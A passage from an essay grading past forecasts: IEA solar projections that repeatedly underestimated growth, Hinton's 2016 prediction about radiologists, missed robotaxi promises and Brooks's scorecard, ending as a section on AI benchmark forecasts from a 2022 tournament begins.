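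It is harder to establish whether the changes after Fukushima have reduced the overall risk. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* said in 2015 that it was too early to tell. The world's reactors have now run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another core melt. The chance of this would be 74% if the true rate were one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and 30% if it were one per 5,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2011 should now be about 71% confident in the lower one. Smaller failures could provide evidence sooner, but outsiders lack a good record of them because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish a historical database of the incidents rated on its own severity scale.

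## Solar power: two decades of forecasts that were too low

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, underestimated solar power in one annual report after another for most of two decades. Solar forecasters can correct a mistake within months, because they find out every spring how many panels the world installed the year before. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, may wait decades for an accident that tests their estimates.

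The errors concern the generating capacity that the world adds each year, measured in gigawatts (GW). In full sun, a gigawatt of panels matches a large nuclear reactor, but over a whole year it averages only about an eighth of that. By the agency's count, the world added 605 GW in 2025, and solar supplied more than 8% of all electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). (PV stands for photovoltaic, the technology in solar panels.)

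### The World Energy Outlook

The agency publishes its *World Energy Outlook* every autumn. It feeds assumptions about economic growth, fuel prices, technology costs and government policy into a large computer model, which calculates how much of each kind of energy the world will produce and use over the following decades. Changing the policy assumptions gives different scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, describes the three main ones in the latest edition:

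- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that governments have already put into law or into force.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force. It leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario starts from a climate target and works backwards to what the world would have to do to meet it.

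Most of the dispute over solar concerns New Policies, the agency's central scenario until 2018. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the scenario assumed governments would keep their current policies and renew any that expired.

### Hoekstra's chart

In May 2017 Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, posted a chart on Twitter that soon became famous among people who follow renewable energy. Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017) says that he plotted the agency's successive predictions of yearly solar additions, beginning with the 2002 edition. A thick black line shows actual yearly additions worldwide, which rise more and more steeply. Thinner lines branch off from it to show each edition's forecast, and nearly all of them stay flat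 or fall.

Hoekstra had data from 13 editions. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) quotes him as saying that "every single time" the IEA had assumed that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". Each year the forecast started from a higher point, to match the latest data, but stayed flat from there.

The table compares four projections with the 605 GW the world added in 2025. The first comes from ScienceAlert, the second from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the third from pv magazine (2022) and the fourth from pv magazine's report on the 2025 edition.

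| Projection | Yearly solar additions | Compared with 605 GW in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW, soon levelling off and then declining | The world added twelve times as much |
| 2018 edition, New Policies | A steady decline to 90 GW by 2035 | The world added nearly seven times the 2035 figure |
| 2022 edition, Net Zero | 650 GW by 2030 | The world was 93% of the way there, five years early |
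| 2025 edition, Current Policies | Stalling at about the 2024 level, roughly 540 GW | The world added 12% more |

The third row, for the Net Zero scenario, is the most surprising. The scenario was meant to show how much effort it would take to meet a demanding climate target. Within three years, the world had nearly reached the pace the scenario required for solar panels, though it was far from meeting the target as a whole.

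### Updating the level and updating the trend

Each year, the agency updated its forecasts to reflect how much solar capacity the world was installing, but it did not update its assumption about how fast that amount was changing.

Additions grew from about 50 GW in 2015 to 605 GW in 2025, or 28% a year on average. At that growth rate, a forecast of no change will be 22% too low after one year, which the forecaster can easily put down to an unusually good year. After five years, it will be 71% too low. Raising the starting point each autumn does not fix this, because the next five-year forecast will also be 71% too low.

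Forecasters should have treated each strong year both as a new measurement and as evidence about whether growth was about to stop. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that solar additions have reached a plateau. She thinks a rise of more than a fifth has a 10% chance in any year if she is right, and a 60% chance if growth is continuing. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the plateau should fall to 60% after one such rise, 20% after a second, and 4% after a third. An analyst who accepts the new figures but again forecasts flat additions is acting as if she were still 90% sure.

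The revisions were also predictable. A consistent forecaster's revisions to an estimate for 2025 should average zero, but the agency kept raising its implied figure for that year, and by 2017 anyone who had seen Hoekstra's chart could guess the direction of the next revision. If the 13 editions had been independent and each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all 13 being too low would have been about 1 in 8,000. They were not independent, since one boom can make several of them too low, but the pattern lasted through both booms and slumps.

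### Thirty years of Outlooks

*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* looks beyond the single technology in Hoekstra's chart to the whole report. This peer-reviewed study by researchers at LUT University in Finland compares the projections in every edition from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and examines business-as-usual scenarios separately from those that aim at a target. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarise it in a 2025 column for pv magazine.

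The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable electricity were far too low, especially for solar. The agency deserves some credit for the demand projections, though demand is much easier to forecast. Demand usually changes by a percent or two a year, so extending the recent trend rarely produces a large error, whereas solar additions can double in three years.

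Lopez and his co-authors also criticise the agency's long-term outlook. In the 2022 Net Zero scenario, yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 and total solar capacity reaches 15,500 GW by 2050, while the model from their own group at LUT gives 63,400 GW. This part of their case compares one model with another, and nobody will know for decades which is closer. The LUT group has long argued for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, so it too has a position to defend.

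The agency revised its forecasts for coal faster than those for solar. *Hits and misses*, the American Enterprise Institute think tank's commentary on the same study, points out that the agency cut its projections of coal-fired electricity sharply in the 2020 to 2022 editions, in its business-as-usual scenarios as well as those built around a climate target. Since the agency could change a trend when it thought the evidence required it, institutional slowness is a less convincing explanation for its record on solar.

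### Why the lines were flat

The explanation that critics give most often concerns the learning curve, the tendency of a mass-produced article to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If x is the total quantity that manufacturers have ever produced, the usual formula is

cost = C × x^(−b)

where C and b are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Koomey gives the historical fall for solar panels as 20 to 25% per doubling, which puts b between 0.32 and 0.42.

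The formula makes constant annual additions hard to believe. The world had roughly 500 GW of panels at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years, as the agency's central scenario roughly implied, would have brought the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. By the formula, panels would then have cost 40 to 49% less, yet annual purchases would not have risen. Koomey calls this a real inconsistency. In practice, cheaper panels attracted more buyers, whose orders made panels cheaper again. According to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), the total had reached about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, a level that additions of 100 GW a year would not have reached until 2041.

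Learning curves alone are not precise enough to settle the matter. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), which reviews the published estimates, warns that the uncertainty in a learning rate can be as large as the rate itself. The error compounds with each doubling. The cost of panels in the example above would fall by only 22% at a learning rate of 10% per doubling, but by 56% at a rate of 30%. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) gives a method for calculating error bars for forecasts based on simple trends over time, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) does the same for learning curves. A modeller who takes the uncertainty seriously should publish a wide range, most of which would lie well above a flat line.

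Old cost figures would have had a similar effect. Between 2018 and 2025, total capacity doubled about every 2.8 years. If costs fell 20% with each doubling, a modeller using prices three years out of date would overstate the cost of panels by about a quarter, and her model would project new gas plants instead. A reader commenting on pv magazine's report of the 2022 edition complained that solar was already cheaper than the agency had expected it to be in 2050. The comment doesn't establish that the agency made this error, but such errors happen when costs fall this fast.

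A third explanation is how the agency treated policy. Koomey compared the scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions and found that yearly solar additions in 2040 were roughly twice as high in the Sustainable Development Scenario, which assumed more ambitious policies, as in the New Policies Scenario. He concluded that the agency regarded policy as the main driver of solar, and perhaps the only one. On that view, growth stops when governments stop adding new support. But solar had grown quickly for years under existing policies, so it is not clear why keeping them would stop growth.

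Some models also cap the share of variable power, because solar panels produce nothing at night and a system that relies on them needs storage, long power lines or customers who can shift their demand. Koomey and colleagues found such caps in the US government's main energy model around 1999. By Koomey's recollection, there were three layers, and they held back wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. He suspects the IEA's model has something similar. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer add that the agency's model seems to count only large utility-owned batteries, leaving out those in homes and electric cars.

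Concern about the grid is legitimate, but it does not explain the shape of the agency's forecasts well. Grid limits should flatten a forecast only after solar has taken a large share of electricity supply. The agency's forecasts went flat in the first year or two, and solar supplied about 2% of the world's electricity in 2018. The assumption about policy explains the shape better, probably combined with costs that fell too slowly in the model. Outsiders cannot test this directly because they cannot run the model.

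Some critics suspect a motive behind the low forecasts. *Off Track* (2018), from Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, says that at least two authors of the latest Outlook at the time were on secondment from oil companies, which kept paying their salaries. Readers should know about such an arrangement, but it does not show that they influenced the solar figures, and the flat forecasts go back to 2002.

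Caution was also reasonable, because fast growth always ends and forecasts that extend it too far can be just as wrong. In the 1970s some people expected the United States to have 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, and it has fewer than 100 today. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. A rule of always raising the forecast for clean technology would have worked well for solar and badly for those. The agency's mistake was to keep predicting an imminent plateau with the same confidence after each year in which none appeared.

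### "It's not a forecast"

The agency responds that its scenarios are not forecasts. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that the agency attributed every error to that distinction.

The distinction is valid up to a point. A scenario built on fixed policies estimates what would happen if governments adopted no new ones. Governments did adopt new policies, so part of the gap between the flat lines and the black line is not model error. The Net Zero scenario should not be scored as a prediction at all.

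But a conditional claim can still be a bad one. The defence covers the whole record only if solar growth depended on new policies every year, and the falling price of panels is strong evidence that it did not. The IEA has since said much the same, writing in *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) that energy policies and climate targets "are not the only forces" behind clean energy, and pointing to "strong cost drivers". According to pv magazine USA, the agency also describes its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets function". Such a model should project markets fairly accurately when its policy assumptions are roughly right.

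Readers treat the central scenario as a forecast. The Kleinman Center's *Unpacking IEA's World Energy Outlook 2017* (2017), from an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, said that New Policies showed "a likely global energy trajectory". When the agency published its 2025 edition, RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reported that many people were asking which scenario was the most likely. A ministry deciding how many power lines to build, or an investor pricing a gas plant that will run until 2050, needs to know what will probably happen, and will use the middle scenario if the agency won't say.

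The agency could end the argument by attaching probabilities to its scenarios. Instead, it wrote in 2024 that the outlook "defies a single view on how the future might unfold". That is candid about the uncertainty, but it gives readers no forecast to check against actual results.

### The agency's actual forecasts

The agency also forecasts renewable energy about five years ahead in a separate report, which gives a main case and a faster one. Because the agency calls these forecasts, it cannot defend them by saying they were not meant as predictions.

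In October 2025 the International Energy Agency cut its forecast for growth in renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* attributes the cut mainly to the early end of federal tax incentives in the United States, along with weaker prospects in China. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*, the agency lowered its forecast for American solar by almost 40% (about 140 GW) and its forecast for renewables in China, where the government had introduced auctions, by 5% (about 129 GW).

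Those two cuts add up to about 270 GW, well short of 900. Most of the rest comes from a difference in the years covered. The older forecast counted additions from 2024 to 2030 and the newer one from 2025 to 2030, so the newer total left out a year in which the world had added around 700 GW. The real reduction was something like 200 GW, or about 4%, far smaller than the headline figure suggested, with higher forecasts for other countries presumably offsetting some of the cuts. This was an ordinary, justified revision. The agency identified the new evidence, the evidence clearly supported a lower forecast, and the size of the change was in proportion to it.

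The solar part of that forecast was 3,600 GW over the six years. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) says that the agency expected nearly 600 GW in 2025 and slightly slower installation from 2026 to 2028. The 2025 figure was right, but the forecast came out in October, when most of the year was over. The agency's figure for 2026, which TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives as a little over 500 GW, will be a much better test of its forecasting.

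### Has the agency corrected the error?

pv magazine USA had already announced a correction in 2020, when it wrote that the agency had finally begun to take solar seriously in its 2019 edition. The agency's projections have certainly risen, from 50 GW a year to more than ten times that.

However, the trend in the 2025 Outlook's Current Policies scenario is flat. Solar additions average about 540 GW a year to 2035, roughly the agency's own count for 2024, the last full year for which it had data. pv magazine reports that additions stall in this scenario largely because of the difficulty of integrating more solar into the grid. Hoekstra charted the same pattern, a flat line drawn from the latest annual figure. Additions in the first year of the 2025 forecast were 12% above the line. Current Policies is deliberately pessimistic about government action, though, and the agency does not present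 it as its best guess.

The agency's medium-term forecast is also flat, and the same excuse does not apply to it. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency forecast 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year over the six years, practically the same as in 2025.

The 2026 Outlook appeared on 19 November, during a crisis over oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz that the agency called the largest energy shock in history. According to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026), the agency expects solar to lead the growth of renewables, and imports of panels and batteries into Africa and Asia rose rapidly during 2026. Yet Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. Hannam (2026), in *"Reality keeps surprising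 the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, presents a new book that repeats the old criticism that the agency's solar forecasts are too low.

This time, however, the plateau may be real. Additions grew by 12% in 2025, less than half the average rate of the previous decade. China installed 368 GW of the 605 GW added worldwide, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), so China's rules can now change the world total. *Global solar*, an outlook from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, says that a change in those rules led to notably fewer Chinese installations in the second half of 2025. Tax incentives in the United States are also ending early. A forecaster who updates the growth trend as well as the current level of additions would have lowered the trend on this evidence, and might well produce a forecast not far above the agency's.

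Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, by contrast, expect the world to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. Additions would have to grow by about 11% a year from the agency's figure of 605 GW for 2025 to reach 1,000 GW in 2030. *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme under the agency's umbrella, puts the 2025 total higher, at about 690 GW, which would require growth of only 8% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from whether a count measures the capacity of the panels or the smaller capacity of their grid connections. Anyone who plans to judge the two forecasts in 2030 should choose one count now.

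If additions do level off at 600 GW, the agency's current forecasters will deserve credit for predicting it. Earlier editions, such as one that forecast a plateau at 50 GW, will still deserve none. It would be no defence to say that only the timing was off, because additions were bound to level off eventually.

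## Radiologists and drivers: replacement by AI predicted too early

Solar forecasters underestimated how fast people would buy a technology that already worked. In the 2010s, several artificial intelligence experts made the opposite mistake when they expected machines to take over the work of drivers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within a few years. Machines can now do much of that work, but in late 2026 American hospitals are short of radiologists and the country has only a few thousand driverless taxis.

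### What Hinton said in 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the radiology prediction at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. The podcast Data Skeptic identifies the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI he had pioneered, would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying it "might be 10 years". He therefore expected this to happen by November 2021, or by November 2026 at the latest. He gave no probability, but "completely obvious" suggests he was nearly certain.

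The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and that nobody objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from his recommendation to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the recommendation also depended on how hospitals work, what the law allows and how many scans patients would want.

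### Ten years of hiring

The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a count cited in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

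Training posts increased too. American hospitals offered 1,129 first- and second-year posts in diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98% of the 2026 posts, according to the trade news site AuntMinnie (2026). Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 total, including related specialties, at a record 1,478.

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a higher figure of $571,000 and reports 7,469 open jobs in May 2026, a fifth of which had been vacant for more than 60 days.

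By 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Radiologists have been slower to use them. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used any AI in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying it reported a high degree of success.

Radiology has roughly 1,000 training posts a year, and training takes at least five years. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken on no trainees from 2017, the country would now be missing about 5,000 radiologists, or one in seven. Hospitals kept training radiologists, but APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reports that the number of applicants has fallen by 15.5% from 2023. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, worries that talk of replacement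 is putting students off. The fall may have other causes, and there are still more applicants than posts.

### Reading images and doing the job

Hinton's claim about reading images has held up better than his advice. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa writes that companies have since built models that beat radiologists at detecting hundreds of diseases in benchmark tests. Hinton was right well before 2021 if "do better" meant detecting one disease at a time in a prepared set of images.

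Hospitals need more than that. Most models detect one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital, where the machines and patients differ. On this broader reading, the claim was false in 2021, and in 2026 it is true for some kinds of scan but not yet for others.

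AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's claim as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021, although the claim it quotes is that deep learning would outperform them. The grade is fair for Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. But it doesn't show whether deep learning reads images better than radiologists do, and it doesn't account for his ten-year limit.

Even a model that read images perfectly would replace only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders. If AI halved the reading time and the other work took as long per scan as before, each scan would need 82% as much of a radiologist's time, and a 22% rise in the number of scans would return the total workload to its earlier level. According to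 Quiroz-Gutierrez, caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

If AI did all the reading, scans would have to rise by 56% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Scans have risen that much before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Faster reading was not the only cause of the growth, since an ageing population and wider insurance coverage also raised demand.

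The calculation depends heavily on the 36% figure. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans. If AI did all the reading for a radiologist who spends 90% of her time on it, only a tenth of her job would remain, and the number of scans would have to rise tenfold to fill her time again.

Concerns about liability protect even those radiologists from replacement for now. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. The FDA therefore requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many insurers refuse to cover it. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

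Hinton could have found out some of this in 2016, when the study of radiologists' time was already four years old. There was also a long record of disappointment with earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that those adopting the software did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists working with the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many of those using the software seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

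Gans and his co-authors looked into what radiologists do for their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. Their forecast was better than Hinton's, although they knew no more about neural networks than he did.

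### How Hinton explained the mistake

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* by email that his prediction about AI replacing radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reproduces much of the article. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* also reports his new forecast that a radiologist and an AI system will together interpret most images.

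The first account understates the forecast's error, because "stop training radiologists" can only be about the job, although "do better than radiologists" may well have referred to reading images.

His second account is much better. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), Hinton called his forecast "a bad prediction". He hadn't expected cheaper reading to lead to so many more scans. He also hadn't known enough about the work, because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked company and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. By identifying the faulty assumption, this admission helps others check whether they are making it about another occupation. Hinton has begun to do this himself with call-centre workers, whom he expects AI to replace because he thinks cheaper calls won't make people want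 many more of them.

He was less accurate about the occasion, telling the interviewer that he hadn't thought of the remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". Gans links to a video of him saying it on stage at the conference, though he may have said it at a hospital too.

Hinton still thinks that AI will eventually read nearly all scans, and he describes his 2016 prediction as "way early". He doesn't say when this will happen, so his revised prediction is harder to prove wrong than the original, which gave a range of dates.

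### The promises about driverless cars

Car companies made more specific promises than Hinton did, and missed them by more.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said in 2016 that the company would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford had no such service in 2021, and in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company developing the technology |
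| General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis on a large scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 |
| Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020, and opened a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat |

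Failed predictions like these were common. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them have fallen due and that none of those has come true, even late. The executives also had something to sell, and Brooks writes that many Tesla buyers paid for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

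Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has since built a real business. It was serving 14 American cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas and gives Bloomberg's fleet estimates for each, which total at least 3,600 cars. That is less than half a percent of the million that Musk promised for 2020. In October, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

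Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. But its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes it harder for Waymo to undercut human drivers.

The cars also need people, much as hospital software does. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote worker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos at dark traffic lights sent more requests than the staff could handle, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. A few thousand robotaxis have not replaced the millions of American drivers.

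### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions of his own about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labels each event NET ("no earlier than") or BY a given year, or NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050). Each year he adds comments and colours the dates to show whether they were accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, but he never alters the original wording.

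Few forecasters submit to anything so demanding, and his cautious predictions have held up well. He predicted that robotaxis would reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, while executives were promising them by about 2020. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026.

The scorecard is less informative than it looks, though, because most of its predictions can be wrong only if the event comes early. Brooks said that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than (NET) 2021. No such lane exists, so the prediction counts as accurate, and it would still count if nobody ever built one. Only one of the 18 items in his table on cars also has a BY date. A forecaster who wrote "NET 2100" beside everything would score almost perfectly. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

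He readily admits when he has been too optimistic. He had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He called himself "way too optimistic", although the prediction was correct as worded. He also admits that he didn't foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, or that the next big thing in AI would be large language models. Most of these admissions fit his view of himself as a realist in a field full of hype.

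Brooks is more lenient with himself when he was too pessimistic. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points would come to a major American city no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he was riding in Waymo's service in San Francisco, and he granted that it "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years ahead of his date. But instead of marking the prediction as wrong, he introduced a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies seem to have delivered something but people are still involved behind the scenes.

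The fair grade is "too pessimistic", because a passenger in San Francisco can hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel. The 2018 item didn't mention remote staff, who don't steer the cars. There is still a reasonable argument for the new grade. People wanted driverless taxis partly to save drivers' wages, and paying remote staff uses up some of that saving. Brooks says that the cars are believed to send a request for help every few miles. He could have graded the 2018 item "too pessimistic" and made a new prediction about how soon the cars will manage without help.

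In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his latest edition, from the summer of 2026, Brooks (2026) uses both the strict and the relaxed definition of driverless. He accepts Waymo's service as driverless when he judges his prediction that 50 big cities won't have robotaxis before 2028. That makes the prediction harder to satisfy, and he deserves credit for it. But for the 2032 item, where the relaxed definition would prove him wrong, he keeps the strict one, which doesn't count the same cars as driverless.

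In the same edition, Brooks decided to leave the long tables of comments out of future updates and declared seven predictions correct before their dates had arrived, including the one about 50 cities. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and couldn't multiply that by five in 2027. Within weeks it had reached 14, so it would need to grow about three and a half times to reach 50. He will probably still be right, but Waymo had nearly tripled its cities in eight months, and he would have lost nothing by waiting until the end of 2027.

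### Whether "right but early" is a defence

Hinton and the car executives combined several claims that a forecaster should estimate separately. Suppose someone in 2016 gave a 90% chance that AI would read most scans as well as radiologists by 2026. She might have given a 30% chance that, if so, regulators and insurers would allow its use without a radiologist, and a 40% chance that demand for radiologists would then fall. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance of the outcome that would have justified closing the training programmes. She could have been nearly as confident as Hinton about the technology and still have advised students to apply.

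Setting the claims out like this also makes them easier to revise fairly. If the capability arrives but adoption lags, she should keep her first number, lower the others, say what she has learned about law or demand, and give a new date. Hinton can no longer fairly say that only the timing was off, because even the ten years he allowed ran out last month.

How much an error in the date matters depends on what people used the forecast for. A student who ignored Hinton and started training in 2017 has been earning a specialist's salary since about 2022. If AI takes over her work in 2040, she will have had 18 years of specialist pay, and the advice will still have been bad. A ten-year delay would hardly matter to a researcher deciding whether computers could ever learn to read scans. Ford and GM were wrong, not just early, because they promised services of their own and then gave up.

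Sceptics can overreach too. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and argues that, since the canary is alive, other workers should feel safer. But the law requires a doctor's signature on a scan, and most occupations have no such protection. Radiologists' survival is therefore weak evidence against a forecast that AI will replace many workers except where the law prevents it, because anyone who made that forecast would also have expected radiologists to keep their jobs.

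Some evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Hinton's prediction. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) reported that in September the journal *Science* published work on a general-purpose medical-imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such systems could remove the need for a separate model for every disease. Smithsonian Magazine describes a Swedish study in which women whose mammograms were read with AI's help had fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, a far better result than the old software achieved.

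Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a column from an AI vendor, disputes this. Both sides have money at stake, since his hospitals pay radiologists and the vendor sells to them.

David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, makes a narrower claim. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him as saying that AI is right 99.97% of the time for low-risk patients whose scans are essentially negative. That would be about 300 errors per million such scans. But someone has to read a scan to know that it is negative, so how often the software calls an abnormal scan negative matters more than this figure.

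Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, wrote in November that radiologists were still in demand and that the San Francisco Bay Area was short about 600 of the technologists who operate the scanners. The Medicare payment rule is probably the best thing to watch for signs of a change in staffing, because hospitals would have little reason to keep a doctor on every routine scan if it changed. John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic made a more modest prediction than Hinton's in May 2025, saying that within five years it would be malpractice for doctors not to use AI.

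## AI benchmarks and mathematics: progress faster than most panels expected

Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores during the same period that Hinton and the car makers were promising too much for AI at work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, that researchers use to score AI systems. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easy to grade because they include a number and usually a date. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to judge the forecasts' accuracy.

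### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people whose forecasts had scored unusually well in earlier tournaments) and 89 were experts. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

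By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of those were about AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
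| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

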